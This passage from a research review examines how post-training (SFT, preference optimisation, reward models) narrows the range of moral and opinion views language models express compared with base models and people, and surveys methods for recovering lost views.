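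A model that always gave the majority's judgement would produce a difference of 0.05 in the band with the most agreement and 0.45 in the band with the least. A model that split its answers evenly would produce the reverse. The GPT models' differences grew as people disagreed more, so they leaned towards a single judgement, though their difference in the most divided band was 0.34 rather than 0.45, which suggests they kept some variety. A model can do well on dilemmas where people agree without ever giving the minority's judgement, so the GPT models' good results there don't show that they represent minority views.

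Russo and colleagues also compared which of 60 values people and models cited to explain their judgements. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same on both lists, so the models mostly cited common values more often and the rest less often.

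Another of their results makes this harder to interpret. Inclusivity, the value that models neglected most, came up only 41% more often in people's explanations than in models'. But going by the shares above, values outside the top ten should come up about three and a half times as often. Both results can be right only if the models cite far more values in total. They might then mention the less common values nearly as often as people do, and autonomy and care much more often.

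The study doesn't identify any of its ten models as a base model, so it can't directly show where the narrowing began. But developers train models on writing like Reddit comments, so the judgements in this comparison resemble those in the training text more than poll answers would. If a base model reproduces the proportions of views in such text, a large difference between a model's judgements and Reddit's would hint that the narrowing began in post-training. However, Reddit is only part of the training text, and the rewritten dilemmas no longer looked like Reddit posts.

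The researchers also gave the models sets of values to reason from, drawn at random according to how often people cited each value on that topic. The average difference fell to 0.08. The models could evidently still reach less common judgements, but the prompts supplied the mix of values.

### Who should get the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The 14 choices came from an earlier study of people, and each model made each choice 60 times.

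On average, 17.3% of people chose against the majority. For eight models, the comparable figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. People therefore made the less common choice about 3 to 70 times as often as the models did.

However, each model's figures seem to compare its answers with its own usual choice, which isn't always the choice most people make. In the two scenarios where the patients differed only in having one dependent or two, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one dependent 82% and 92% of the time, although people favoured patients with more dependents. So a model can narrow its answers around a position that most people reject. This fits the theory of reward training, in which a model comes to favour the answer that earns more reward, whether or not that answer is popular.

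Some of the models' apparent certainty also depended on the prompt. When the researchers changed which patient they described first, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preference in 36% of the scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched.

In another version of the task, respondents could choose to flip a coin. People used this option in most scenarios, but models seldom did, even when the researchers reworded it to say, for example, that both patients deserved the kidney. Some people may choose the coin because they believe neither patient has a stronger claim. If so, it is another example of a third position that models rarely take.

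Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning four smaller models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. The fine-tuned Qwen3 14B predicted people's choices between the two patients 77% of the time, up from 58%. All four models also began to choose the coin flip, which none had done before. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore bring back an answer that a model never gave by default, but it didn't teach these models when to give it. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

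The paper calls the versions before this training "base models", but they appear to have already been through post-training. So although the study shows that assistants' moral choices are much less varied than people's, it can't show whether the same is true of models straight from pretraining.

### Variety within one person and between people

Varied answers don't necessarily come from people with different views. One undecided person asked 100 times could produce the same split as 100 people with firm opinions. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated these possibilities by asking each simulated person twice for the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". A human's two answers tend to be closer to each other than to other people's answers, which suggests real differences between individuals.

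People averaged 15.82 on a score based on this difference, and every model scored lower. In a similar test, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third, and only a few models matched people. Describing a person in the prompt was not an effective way to get a different outlook, because it increased diversity less than adding unrelated or scrambled text.

Across the models, preference optimisation lowered the colour score by about 0.5, which is small compared with the human figure. It also lowered diversity in the comparisons of animals and politicians. But the study provides very little evidence about base models. Only one of its five pairs included a base model, Llama 2, which gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both sets of results.

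The remaining comparisons, mostly between instruction-tuned models and models with preference optimisation, suggest that preference optimisation narrows answers somewhat further than instruction tuning does. This is uncertain because in some pairs the developers trained the two versions separately from the same base model, possibly with different instruction data. Associating a word with a colour is also very different from holding a moral view.

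### From economic opinions to moral views

Post-trained models gave a narrow range of answers about economics, everyday conflicts and kidneys, so they probably do the same on most moral questions. The evidence that base models are closer to people is much less general. Grief-Albert and colleagues' questions were about economics, and at least one asked about the respondent's household finances, which is not a moral question. Sorensen and colleagues' matched pairs answered some moral questions, such as whether divorce is acceptable, but they did so by choosing lettered options.

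Post-training could affect moral views more than economic opinions, because developers have more reason to shape what an assistant says about abortion or euthanasia than about household finances. By some measures it could also affect them less, because an assistant may respond to a moral question by surveying several positions. The economic results don't settle whether the effect on moral views would be larger or smaller.

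The moral studies also involve fairly large minorities. In the kidney choices, one person in six on average took the less common side, and on the most divided Reddit dilemmas nearly half did. In both tasks the prompt named the possible judgements, so a model didn't have to generate the minority's position itself.

A more direct test would put open moral questions to people and to matched base and post-trained models, then compare how often each view came up. If post-training halved a view's share from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 answers from each model to a single question to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, whereas Grief-Albert and colleagues collected 100.

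## Experiments that follow a model through post-training

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can show that the range of answers narrowed, but not when. The timing matters because the strong suppression explanation predicts that minority views survive SFT and disappear during preference optimisation. Researchers can check this by testing checkpoints from different stages of post-training. In the experiments so far, much of the change happens during SFT. The further effect of preference optimisation depends largely on whether the preferred and rejected answers take different positions.

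### Stances change early in SFT

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion. They tested each checkpoint on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people from 75 countries had with language models. One question was, "Do you think we should close the gates and stop immigration?"

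Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's questions. A rise of 0.38 in the neutral share would be, for example, a rise from 20% to 58%.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two public datasets. WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions, mostly for routine tasks, with answers by text-davinci-003. The table shows how the smaller Llama's shares changed between the base model and the end of SFT.

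| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Climate change action | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

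WildChat and Alpaca are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, but training on them also caused large changes in the stances it expressed. After training on WildChat, support and opposition both fell on all 11 topics, and neutral answers replaced them. After training on Alpaca, the neutral share never moved by more than 0.14, but opposition fell on ten of the 11 topics.

The content of the datasets explains the difference fairly well. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples similar to their test questions. About 63% of the matches in WildChat were neutral, while 62% in Alpaca were supportive. SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so models trained on these datasets should differ in roughly this way. The change was also quick. With WildChat, nearly every share in the smaller Llama was close to its highest or lowest value by the first saved checkpoint, about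 9% of the way through SFT.

One question was whether abortion should be completely legal and free under any circumstances. A sample answer from the base Llama supported legal, free abortion for the first three months and a ban after that, except in medical emergencies. The WildChat version's answer took no position and summarised the debate, listing the base model's compromise as one of several views. The Alpaca version's answer was yes, with no mention of the compromise.

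The table also implies that at least 43% of the base model's answers opposed abortion, since that share fell by 0.43. Neutral answers rose by 0.73, so at most 27% of the WildChat version's answers can have taken a side. The base model's answers therefore included both sides of this debate, and SFT removed most of that before any preference optimisation.

However, the stance scores are a crude measure of which views remain. The "neutral" label covers refusals, hedges and careful surveys of both sides. A position that doesn't fit the debate, such as the base model's compromise, has no label of its own. The scores also average over 50 questions, so a model with 50% support on a topic might sometimes support it and sometimes oppose it on every question, or always support it on half the questions and always oppose it on the rest.

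### Ordinary preference data changes less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further on two widely used sets of preference comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They used three algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO carries out the penalised reward training of RLHF, and SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference.

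They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for abortion, where no share moved by more than 0.13. The description fits climate change less well, because SimPO raised support by 0.27 and lowered the neutral share by 0.24, nearly reversing the 0.25 increase in the neutral share from SFT on WildChat.

The direction of these changes fits the strong suppression explanation less well than their size does. The neutral share fell in all nine tabulated combinations of three algorithms and three topics, so preference optimisation made the model more willing to take a side. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost neutral share went to support, but with DPO, opposition rose by 0.06 to 0.10.

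They argue that the changes were modest because the two answers in a pair usually express the same position. In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the preferred and rejected answers had almost identical stance scores, and many pairs differed only in style or tone. When two positions receive almost the same reward, training should leave the odds between them nearly unchanged.

### Widening the gap on purpose

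To test this, they collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write one reply supporting the topic and one opposing it for each prompt. In one version of the dataset the supporting reply was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing reply was. The table shows how far the preferred stance rose in the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
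|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

The DPO column shows that preference optimisation can overturn what SFT established. Opposition to abortion must have risen from at most 10% of answers to at least 90%, which multiplies its odds by 81 or more. DPO could remove a minority view just as thoroughly if raters consistently preferred answers on the other side. The weak effect of ordinary preference data therefore comes at least partly from the data itself.

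Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours and only partly shifts it towards one it rarely takes. Their immigration results fit this only by a small margin, and DPO moved the model further towards opposing abortion than towards supporting it.

Different learning rates also complicate their comparison between algorithms. They attribute PPO's small effects to its penalty, and they did find larger changes when they weakened it. But they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, so the differences in the table may partly reflect how much training each model received. PPO's effects weren't always small, either. After SFT on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 when the opposing replies were preferred. The paper prints the same figures for Llama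 and Qwen in that experiment, so at least one set must be a mistake.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues followed a developer's full post-training recipe by testing 13 released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whereas Bhatia and colleagues built small pipelines of their own. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summarising news, writing stories, solving maths problems and answering PRISM questions. Their main measure was semantic diversity. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score was the average distance between embeddings.

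By a related measure, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, and the finished models' answers to about 1.8. The next table shows where the loss occurred, as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
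| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think row contradicts the claim that preference optimisation does all the narrowing. The Instruct row is easy to misread because its developers started SFT from the Think checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already fallen to 38% of the base model's diversity. SFT on the Instruct data then widened the range of answers, bringing diversity back up to 62%.

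DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. In Think it removed 4 of 38, about a tenth. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers have already converged, the preferred and rejected answers differ too little for DPO to learn much from them. *Value Drifts* gives a similar explanation, but for answers that take similar stances rather than answers that are similar in general.

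They link the steep loss in Think to its SFT examples, which came from only two other models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. This is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways. The Instruct data has no reasoning traces and includes examples of software function calls, and its preference pairs come partly from a different process. Nobody repeated the training with only the number of source models changed.

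RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This training had no penalty for moving away from the base model, so the result fits the prediction that weakening the penalty does little harm when the reward doesn't favour one view over another.

RL-Zero isn't a way to build a pluralistic assistant, though. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories above the base model's only about half the time. Some of the diversity probably survived because training had little effect on open-ended writing.

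Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the narrowing occurred because Think reasons before it answers. When they made the model answer directly, its accuracy on hard problems fell, but its answers remained about as similar to one another as before. This suggests that the narrowing is in the trained parameters.

### What a diversity score says about moral views

On the PRISM questions, the ones closest to moral disagreement, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, compared with 62% for its SFT stage averaged over all tasks. The 78% figure doesn't show that Think lost about four-fifths of its moral views.

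Varied wording does not show that a model's content is varied. On story writing, Think's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the finished model's stories were more similar in meaning.

Diversity of meaning is closer to what matters, but it is still not the same as diversity of moral stance. "Euthanasia is always wrong" and "Euthanasia is never wrong" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words, while two answers that reach the same verdict through different anecdotes may be far apart. If a model describes the same two positions every time, its answers will look nearly identical even though each contains both views.

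Karouzos and colleagues also had a classifier judge whether pairs of the same answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, contradictions still outweighed agreements in Think's answers, but not in Instruct's. Think's answers may therefore have kept some opposing positions despite their similar content, but the researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different stances or incoherence.

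Some of the lost variety may also have been worthless. On tasks with correct answers, the loss of wrong answers can be separated from a loss of variety among the right ones. Counting only correct answers left 83% of the drop in variety on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% on one programming test. PRISM's questions have no answer key, so the two can't be separated there. However, a judge model preferred the finished models' PRISM answers to the base model's more than 80% of the time, which suggests that at least part of the lost variety came from poor answers.

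This study provides good evidence about when answers became more alike, but only weak evidence about which moral positions went missing. A useful follow-up would use the same checkpoints and label the position each answer takes on a moral question, with enough samples to detect rare positions.

### Narrowness that SFT can inherit

Together, these two studies make it hard to defend the strong suppression explanation's claim about which stage narrows a model. Preference optimisation could still be a cause, because the models that wrote many of the SFT examples had already been through post-training.

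WildChat's neutral answers came from ChatGPT, and Bhatia and colleagues note that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had a reputation for refusing too often or staying neutral. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF. If preference optimisation made one of these models avoid or favour a position, SFT on its answers would pass that tendency to the new model. The new model would then appear to lose the view during SFT, before any preference optimisation of its own.

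Replacing the SFT examples with varied human answers should help developers if the examples are narrow because of how earlier models were trained, but it may not if imitation itself causes the loss. Neither study compared SFT on model-written answers to moral questions with SFT on human-written ones. Diversity recovered under the broader Instruct data, which is some evidence that the choice of examples matters a good deal, although many of those examples also came from models.

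### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They examined what happens to the opposing view when every training example favours the same side, and whether a model can still take that view on request.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work, such as individualism versus collectivism. For instance, a question on tolerance of uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which makes 12 training runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reward training on Llama 3.1.

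Each run used only 219 to 254 questions. The researchers kept all questions about work and family out of training to see whether a preference learned from, say, questions about education would carry over to new topics.

Under SFT, the models learned to choose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened for both sides of all six dimensions, even where the original model had leaned the other way. The models also favored the trained side when they answered in their own words, although they had trained only on choices between two options. DPO and reward training had the same kind of effect.

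The second result is more worrying for minority views. Before training, the models could usually take either side when prompted to. For example, one prompt asked them to put individual autonomy first, even if they would otherwise recommend something else. As training went on, the models became worse at following instructions to take the untrained side, including on new topics. When they failed, they chose the trained side regardless of the prompt. With DPO and reward training, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model made this decline larger.

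The damage appeared later in free writing than in multiple-choice answers. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the untrained side's option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also eroded as training continued. A multiple-choice test can therefore suggest that a model has lost a view it can still express. A little additional training was also enough to reverse the loss.

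The runs are direct evidence that post-training can cause narrowing, because they started from the same model and differed in which side the examples favoured. The starting models could express both sides, so scarcity in the pretraining text can't explain the loss. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone was enough to cause it.

It is much less certain how far the result applies to real assistants. Dierking and colleagues chose a completely one-sided signal to make the effect visible, and they say their setup isn't meant to represent deployed models. A real SFT dataset mixes many tasks, only a small part of it bears on any one moral question, and its examples may disagree with each other. *Value Drifts* found that ordinary preference pairs rarely contrast different stances. Olmo 3's SFT data is nearly one-sided on some political issues, but political documents make up less than 3% of it.

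The exact size of the effects is also open to doubt. Each configuration had a single training run, so the results don't show how much chance contributed. The multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of the letters A and B. In most of the reward-training setups, the two letters together ended up with less than 40% of the probability, so the test sometimes ranked two answers that the model had become unlikely to give. Both sides of a question about holiday planning are commonly held, so the study shows what happens to a view that training opposes, which is not quite the same as a view that few people hold.

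### Whose judgements enter

When preferred and rejected answers do take different positions, the outcome depends on who chose between them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses to gender-related prompts. The participants gave 27,375 ratings of qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time.

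Some of the disagreement was related to gender, politics and race. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, each on one group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on the ratings of liberals or white participants scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on the ratings of conservatives or Black participants. The differences were only three to five percentage points, perhaps partly because members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a demographic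 group is a poor stand-in for a shared moral view.

The method developers used to combine the ratings made a bigger difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity relative to a model with no fine-tuning.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
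| Use only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information that majority voting throws away. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern, since keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity would discard most of the responses. But averaging also leaves one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

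This supports the theoretical worry that pooled votes lose information about minorities. But the researchers measured how toxic the answers were, not how many positions they expressed, and a model could become less toxic while expressing fewer positions. The result therefore doesn't show that keeping the ratings would preserve minority views.

Post-training often places a reward model between the raters and the language model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) asked whose opinions these reward models favour. Yang gave seven open reward models 493 questions from the OpinionQA polls and recorded the reward for each possible answer. Yang then converted the rewards into an opinion distribution for each model and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

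The reward models differed a good deal in how closely they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They matched people from the American South, people with less education and people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well. They matched some religious groups and people with strong political views, on either side, less well.

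If this ranking is real, preference optimisation would tend to push different assistants towards the same groups' opinions. But the ranking may partly be the artefact that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in surveys of base models. A reward model that gives all the options similar rewards will most resemble the groups whose answers are most evenly divided, even if it doesn't favour their opinions. In these polls, those groups include political moderates and people with low incomes.

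With the usual penalty, the size of the reward gap between answers matters as well as their ranking. A reward model that barely separates the options would therefore do much less harm to a minority view than one with the same ranking and larger gaps. Yang argues instead that reward models with the same rankings would produce the same language model.

Yang also prompted the reward models to take a particular group's perspective, using a short biography, an instruction or a survey answer. The prompts had very little effect, and most of the reward models matched a group better without them. A developer who wants the rewards to reflect a particular minority's judgement will probably have to collect that minority's ratings and train on them.

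## Whether views missing by default can be recovered

If a post-trained model almost never gives a view by default, researchers can try to recover it. The amount they have to add before the view returns is evidence about whether it was lost through skewed training text or through post-training.

In the running example, a view fell from 4% of the base model's answers to 0.2% after post-training. Suppose a researcher rewords the question without mentioning the view, and its share rises to 4%. The new wording didn't supply the view, so the model had already learned it and post-training had suppressed it. Now suppose the view returns only after the researcher trains the model on essays defending it. The same training might teach the view to a model that had never encountered it, so the result doesn't show where the loss occurred.

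Failure to recover a view is harder to interpret, because it can happen even when the pretraining text contained the view. The prompt may have been too weak or the sample too small, or post-training may have damaged the model's ability to give the view on request.

| Intervention | What it adds | What it shows if the view returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the change in the model's weights | Nothing | Post-training suppressed the view |
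| Ask for several answers, or vary the wording | Nothing about the view | The model had learned the view, but its default answers hid it |
| Name the view and ask for a defence | The view's name | The model can express it, but its natural share is unknown |
| Train on which answer fits which view | Labels, but no arguments | The model kept the view's content, learned the task, or both |
| Train on new answers | New text | Nothing about where the view was lost |

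### Reversing the weight change

Post-training changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers who have the weights from before and after post-training can subtract part of the change while keeping the prompt the same. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports this experiment on two model families. The researchers asked the models for answers in stated proportions, such as heads half the time, and measured the total variation distance between the requested proportions and those in the answers.

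| Share of the weight change applied | OLMo 2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The distance from the requested proportions grew as more of the change was applied, even past the amount in the released model. Further training doesn't always increase this distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of extra tokens without instructions, came slightly closer to the requested proportions than its base model did.

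Removing the whole change gives back the base model, so testing for a moral view this way is the same as asking the base model. Removing only part of the change could be more useful. If a view's share rose steadily as researchers removed more of it, that would be direct evidence of suppression. But researchers have so far run the experiment only on coin flips, numbers and similar requests, and outsiders can't run it on assistants whose base weights are secret.

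### Asking for several answers

Raising the sampling temperature can fail to recover rare answers, because post-trained models sometimes put nearly all the probability on one answer. On some of these requests, GPT-4o favoured its top answer over the next by more than 14 in log odds, or over a million to one. Temperature divides the log odds, so getting from 14 to a 70–30 split, which has log odds of 0.85, would take a temperature of about 17. The interface allowed at most 2.

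Asking the model to describe the distribution works better. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting an opinion distribution from post-trained models: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, asking for 30 answers in a single reply, and asking for percentages. The questions covered American opinion, international opinion and how likely people were to read particular books. The table shows the average total variation distance (TVD) between the models' distributions and the real answers of groups such as Democrats or women.

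| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

A guess that spreads probability equally across the answers would score 0.363. The letter probabilities did worse than that, and the other two methods did better. Some of the gap between the last two columns is due to chance, because 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

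These figures measure more than recovery, because they average over prompts that only named the group and prompts that also gave the model new information, the group's real answers to five similar questions. A model may also have learned some percentages from published polls. It couldn't have done that for the book ratings, because Meister and colleagues collected those themselves. All the models were harder to steer on books than on American opinion, as we would expect if memorised polls helped, though party and sex may also reveal less about someone's taste in books.

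The stated percentages were about as accurate as an outsider's guess. On American opinion and books, people who estimated these groups' answers had an average TVD of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the opposing party's opinions.

There is better evidence that default answers hide what a model has learned. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared GPT-4o's descriptions of public opinion with the answers it gave as 100 different people. Its errors on the two tasks were almost unrelated across questions (correlation 0.008). Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were closer to the real poll than its simulated answers were (errors of 0.339 and 0.494). Missing information therefore doesn't explain why the simulated answers were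 so narrow.

The researchers also varied the question's wording, the order of the options and where the description of the person appeared. None of these changes contains information about how opinion is split. On Qwen3 8B, the changes moved the combined answers closer to the distribution the model itself described, reducing the total variation distance between the two from 0.507 to 0.291. The answers ended up closer to that distribution than to an even split, so the changes did more than add noise.

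On five open-ended survey tasks, which had no options to reorder, rephrasing alone raised the entropy of four models' answers by an average of 0.98, equivalent to having 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Of these results, the rephrasing result comes closest to showing that a light intervention can recover hidden variety, although it doesn't show which views returned. The method also can't add options that a model's learned distribution excludes, so it can't correct a skew in the training text.

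Zhang and colleagues' verbalised sampling is a similar approach that asks a model for several responses and the probability of each. VentureBeat gives one version of the prompt: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly. On 100 opinion questions, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found no significant difference between this method and asking for the distribution.

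Asking for probabilities may not make the answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalised sampling with a plain request for many answers at once. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalised sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

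A list of answers is also a poor measure of a view's share. If the base model expresses a view 4% of the time, five independent answers at that rate would usually miss it. But a request for five answers at once encourages the model to make them different, so the view could appear in nearly every list and make up a fifth of each one. Its appearance would show that the model had kept the view, but to check whether it had returned at its earlier share, researchers would have to compare the probability the model gave it with the base model's rate.

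### Training a model to recognise the other side

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value disagreement, and their experiments show how a model can fail to give a view that it still has. To test recognition, they described one side, showed the model two answers and asked which of them expressed that side. A question counted as recognised only if the model chose correctly for both sides. To test steering, they told the model to answer from each side in turn, and again counted a question only if the model succeeded for both.

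They then trained the Llama 3.1 models further on recognition questions alone. They also repeated the whole experiment with poll questions on which the majorities of two groups take opposite sides. The political questions divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, and the religious ones divide atheists from Protestants.

| Questions | Ability | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
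|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Everyday decisions | Steering | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Politics | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Politics | Steering | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Religion | Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Religion | Steering | 42% | 32% | 78% |

On everyday decisions, recognition and steering both collapsed. Dierking and colleagues label this a "can't" failure, meaning that the model can't identify the answer that fits the requested view. But a model that ignored the description and always picked the trained side would score zero on recognition, while one that guessed at random would score about 25%. The recognition score of 11% suggests that the models mostly kept picking the trained side whatever the prompt asked, so they may still have been able to tell the answers apart.

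The models' written answers support this interpretation. Late in the one-sided training, the models could follow both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers removed the options and told the models to take the untrained side, their answers still leaned toward it, averaging 4.89 on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the requested side. The original model averaged 6.28.

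Recognition training restored the models' ability to take the other side on request, but mostly didn't change their default. On neutral questions about everyday decisions, the models still chose the trained side 90% of the time on average, down from 100%, although one of the 12 models fell to 35%.

The training may also have taught the models how to do the test. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one could help with the other. On everyday decisions, both abilities rose above their original levels. The political results are stronger evidence of this, because recognition rose to 64% from an original level of only 13%, so the training can't have been just restoring an ability the model had originally shown.

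Still, the training probably didn't teach the views themselves. Each model saw labelled answers to about 220 to 250 questions, with no arguments for either side, and the gains carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The models must have kept a good deal of information about what a collectivist, for example, would choose. Giving the original model the same recognition training would be a useful control. If it reached the same scores, the gain above the original level would come from learning the task.

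### Retraining on varied answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried a heavier intervention, training models on data from more than 40 sources, including people's survey answers, their preferences between chatbot replies, and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many answers, such as one person's responses to a survey. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers. As in pretraining, it predicts best when it matches the spread of the real answers.

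One study first compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In many of the tasks, the model had to predict a person's next answer from examples of their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tasks that test general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could therefore still learn from examples, but they often did worse when the examples called for an answer different from their usual one.

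Spectrum Tuning mostly restored this kind of steerability to the pretrained level, and sometimes raised it above that level. It also improved how well the models matched a population's answers, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence on seven datasets held out of training.

| Version | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the pretrained weights | 0.069 |
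| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned weights | 0.069 |

By this measure, retraining completely reversed the damage from instruction tuning. But it took 38,800 new training sequences, many of them containing people's opinions, so we can't tell from the recovery whether a particular view had survived instruction tuning. The two retrained versions also reached the same average from very different starting points, which suggests that the new data accounted for much of the result. In a smaller test on pretrained models, Sorensen and colleagues found a divergence of 0.086 after training on 3,900 sequences of their varied data, and 0.111 after training on the same number of sequences about general abilities.

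However, the training didn't include the seven test datasets. A retrained model must have predicted people's answers to those questions using what it had learned earlier, patterns in the new surveys, or both. Researchers could separate these two sources by retraining an instruction-tuned model only on random draws, which would train it to vary its answers without giving it information about people's opinions.

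### Moral concepts inside the network

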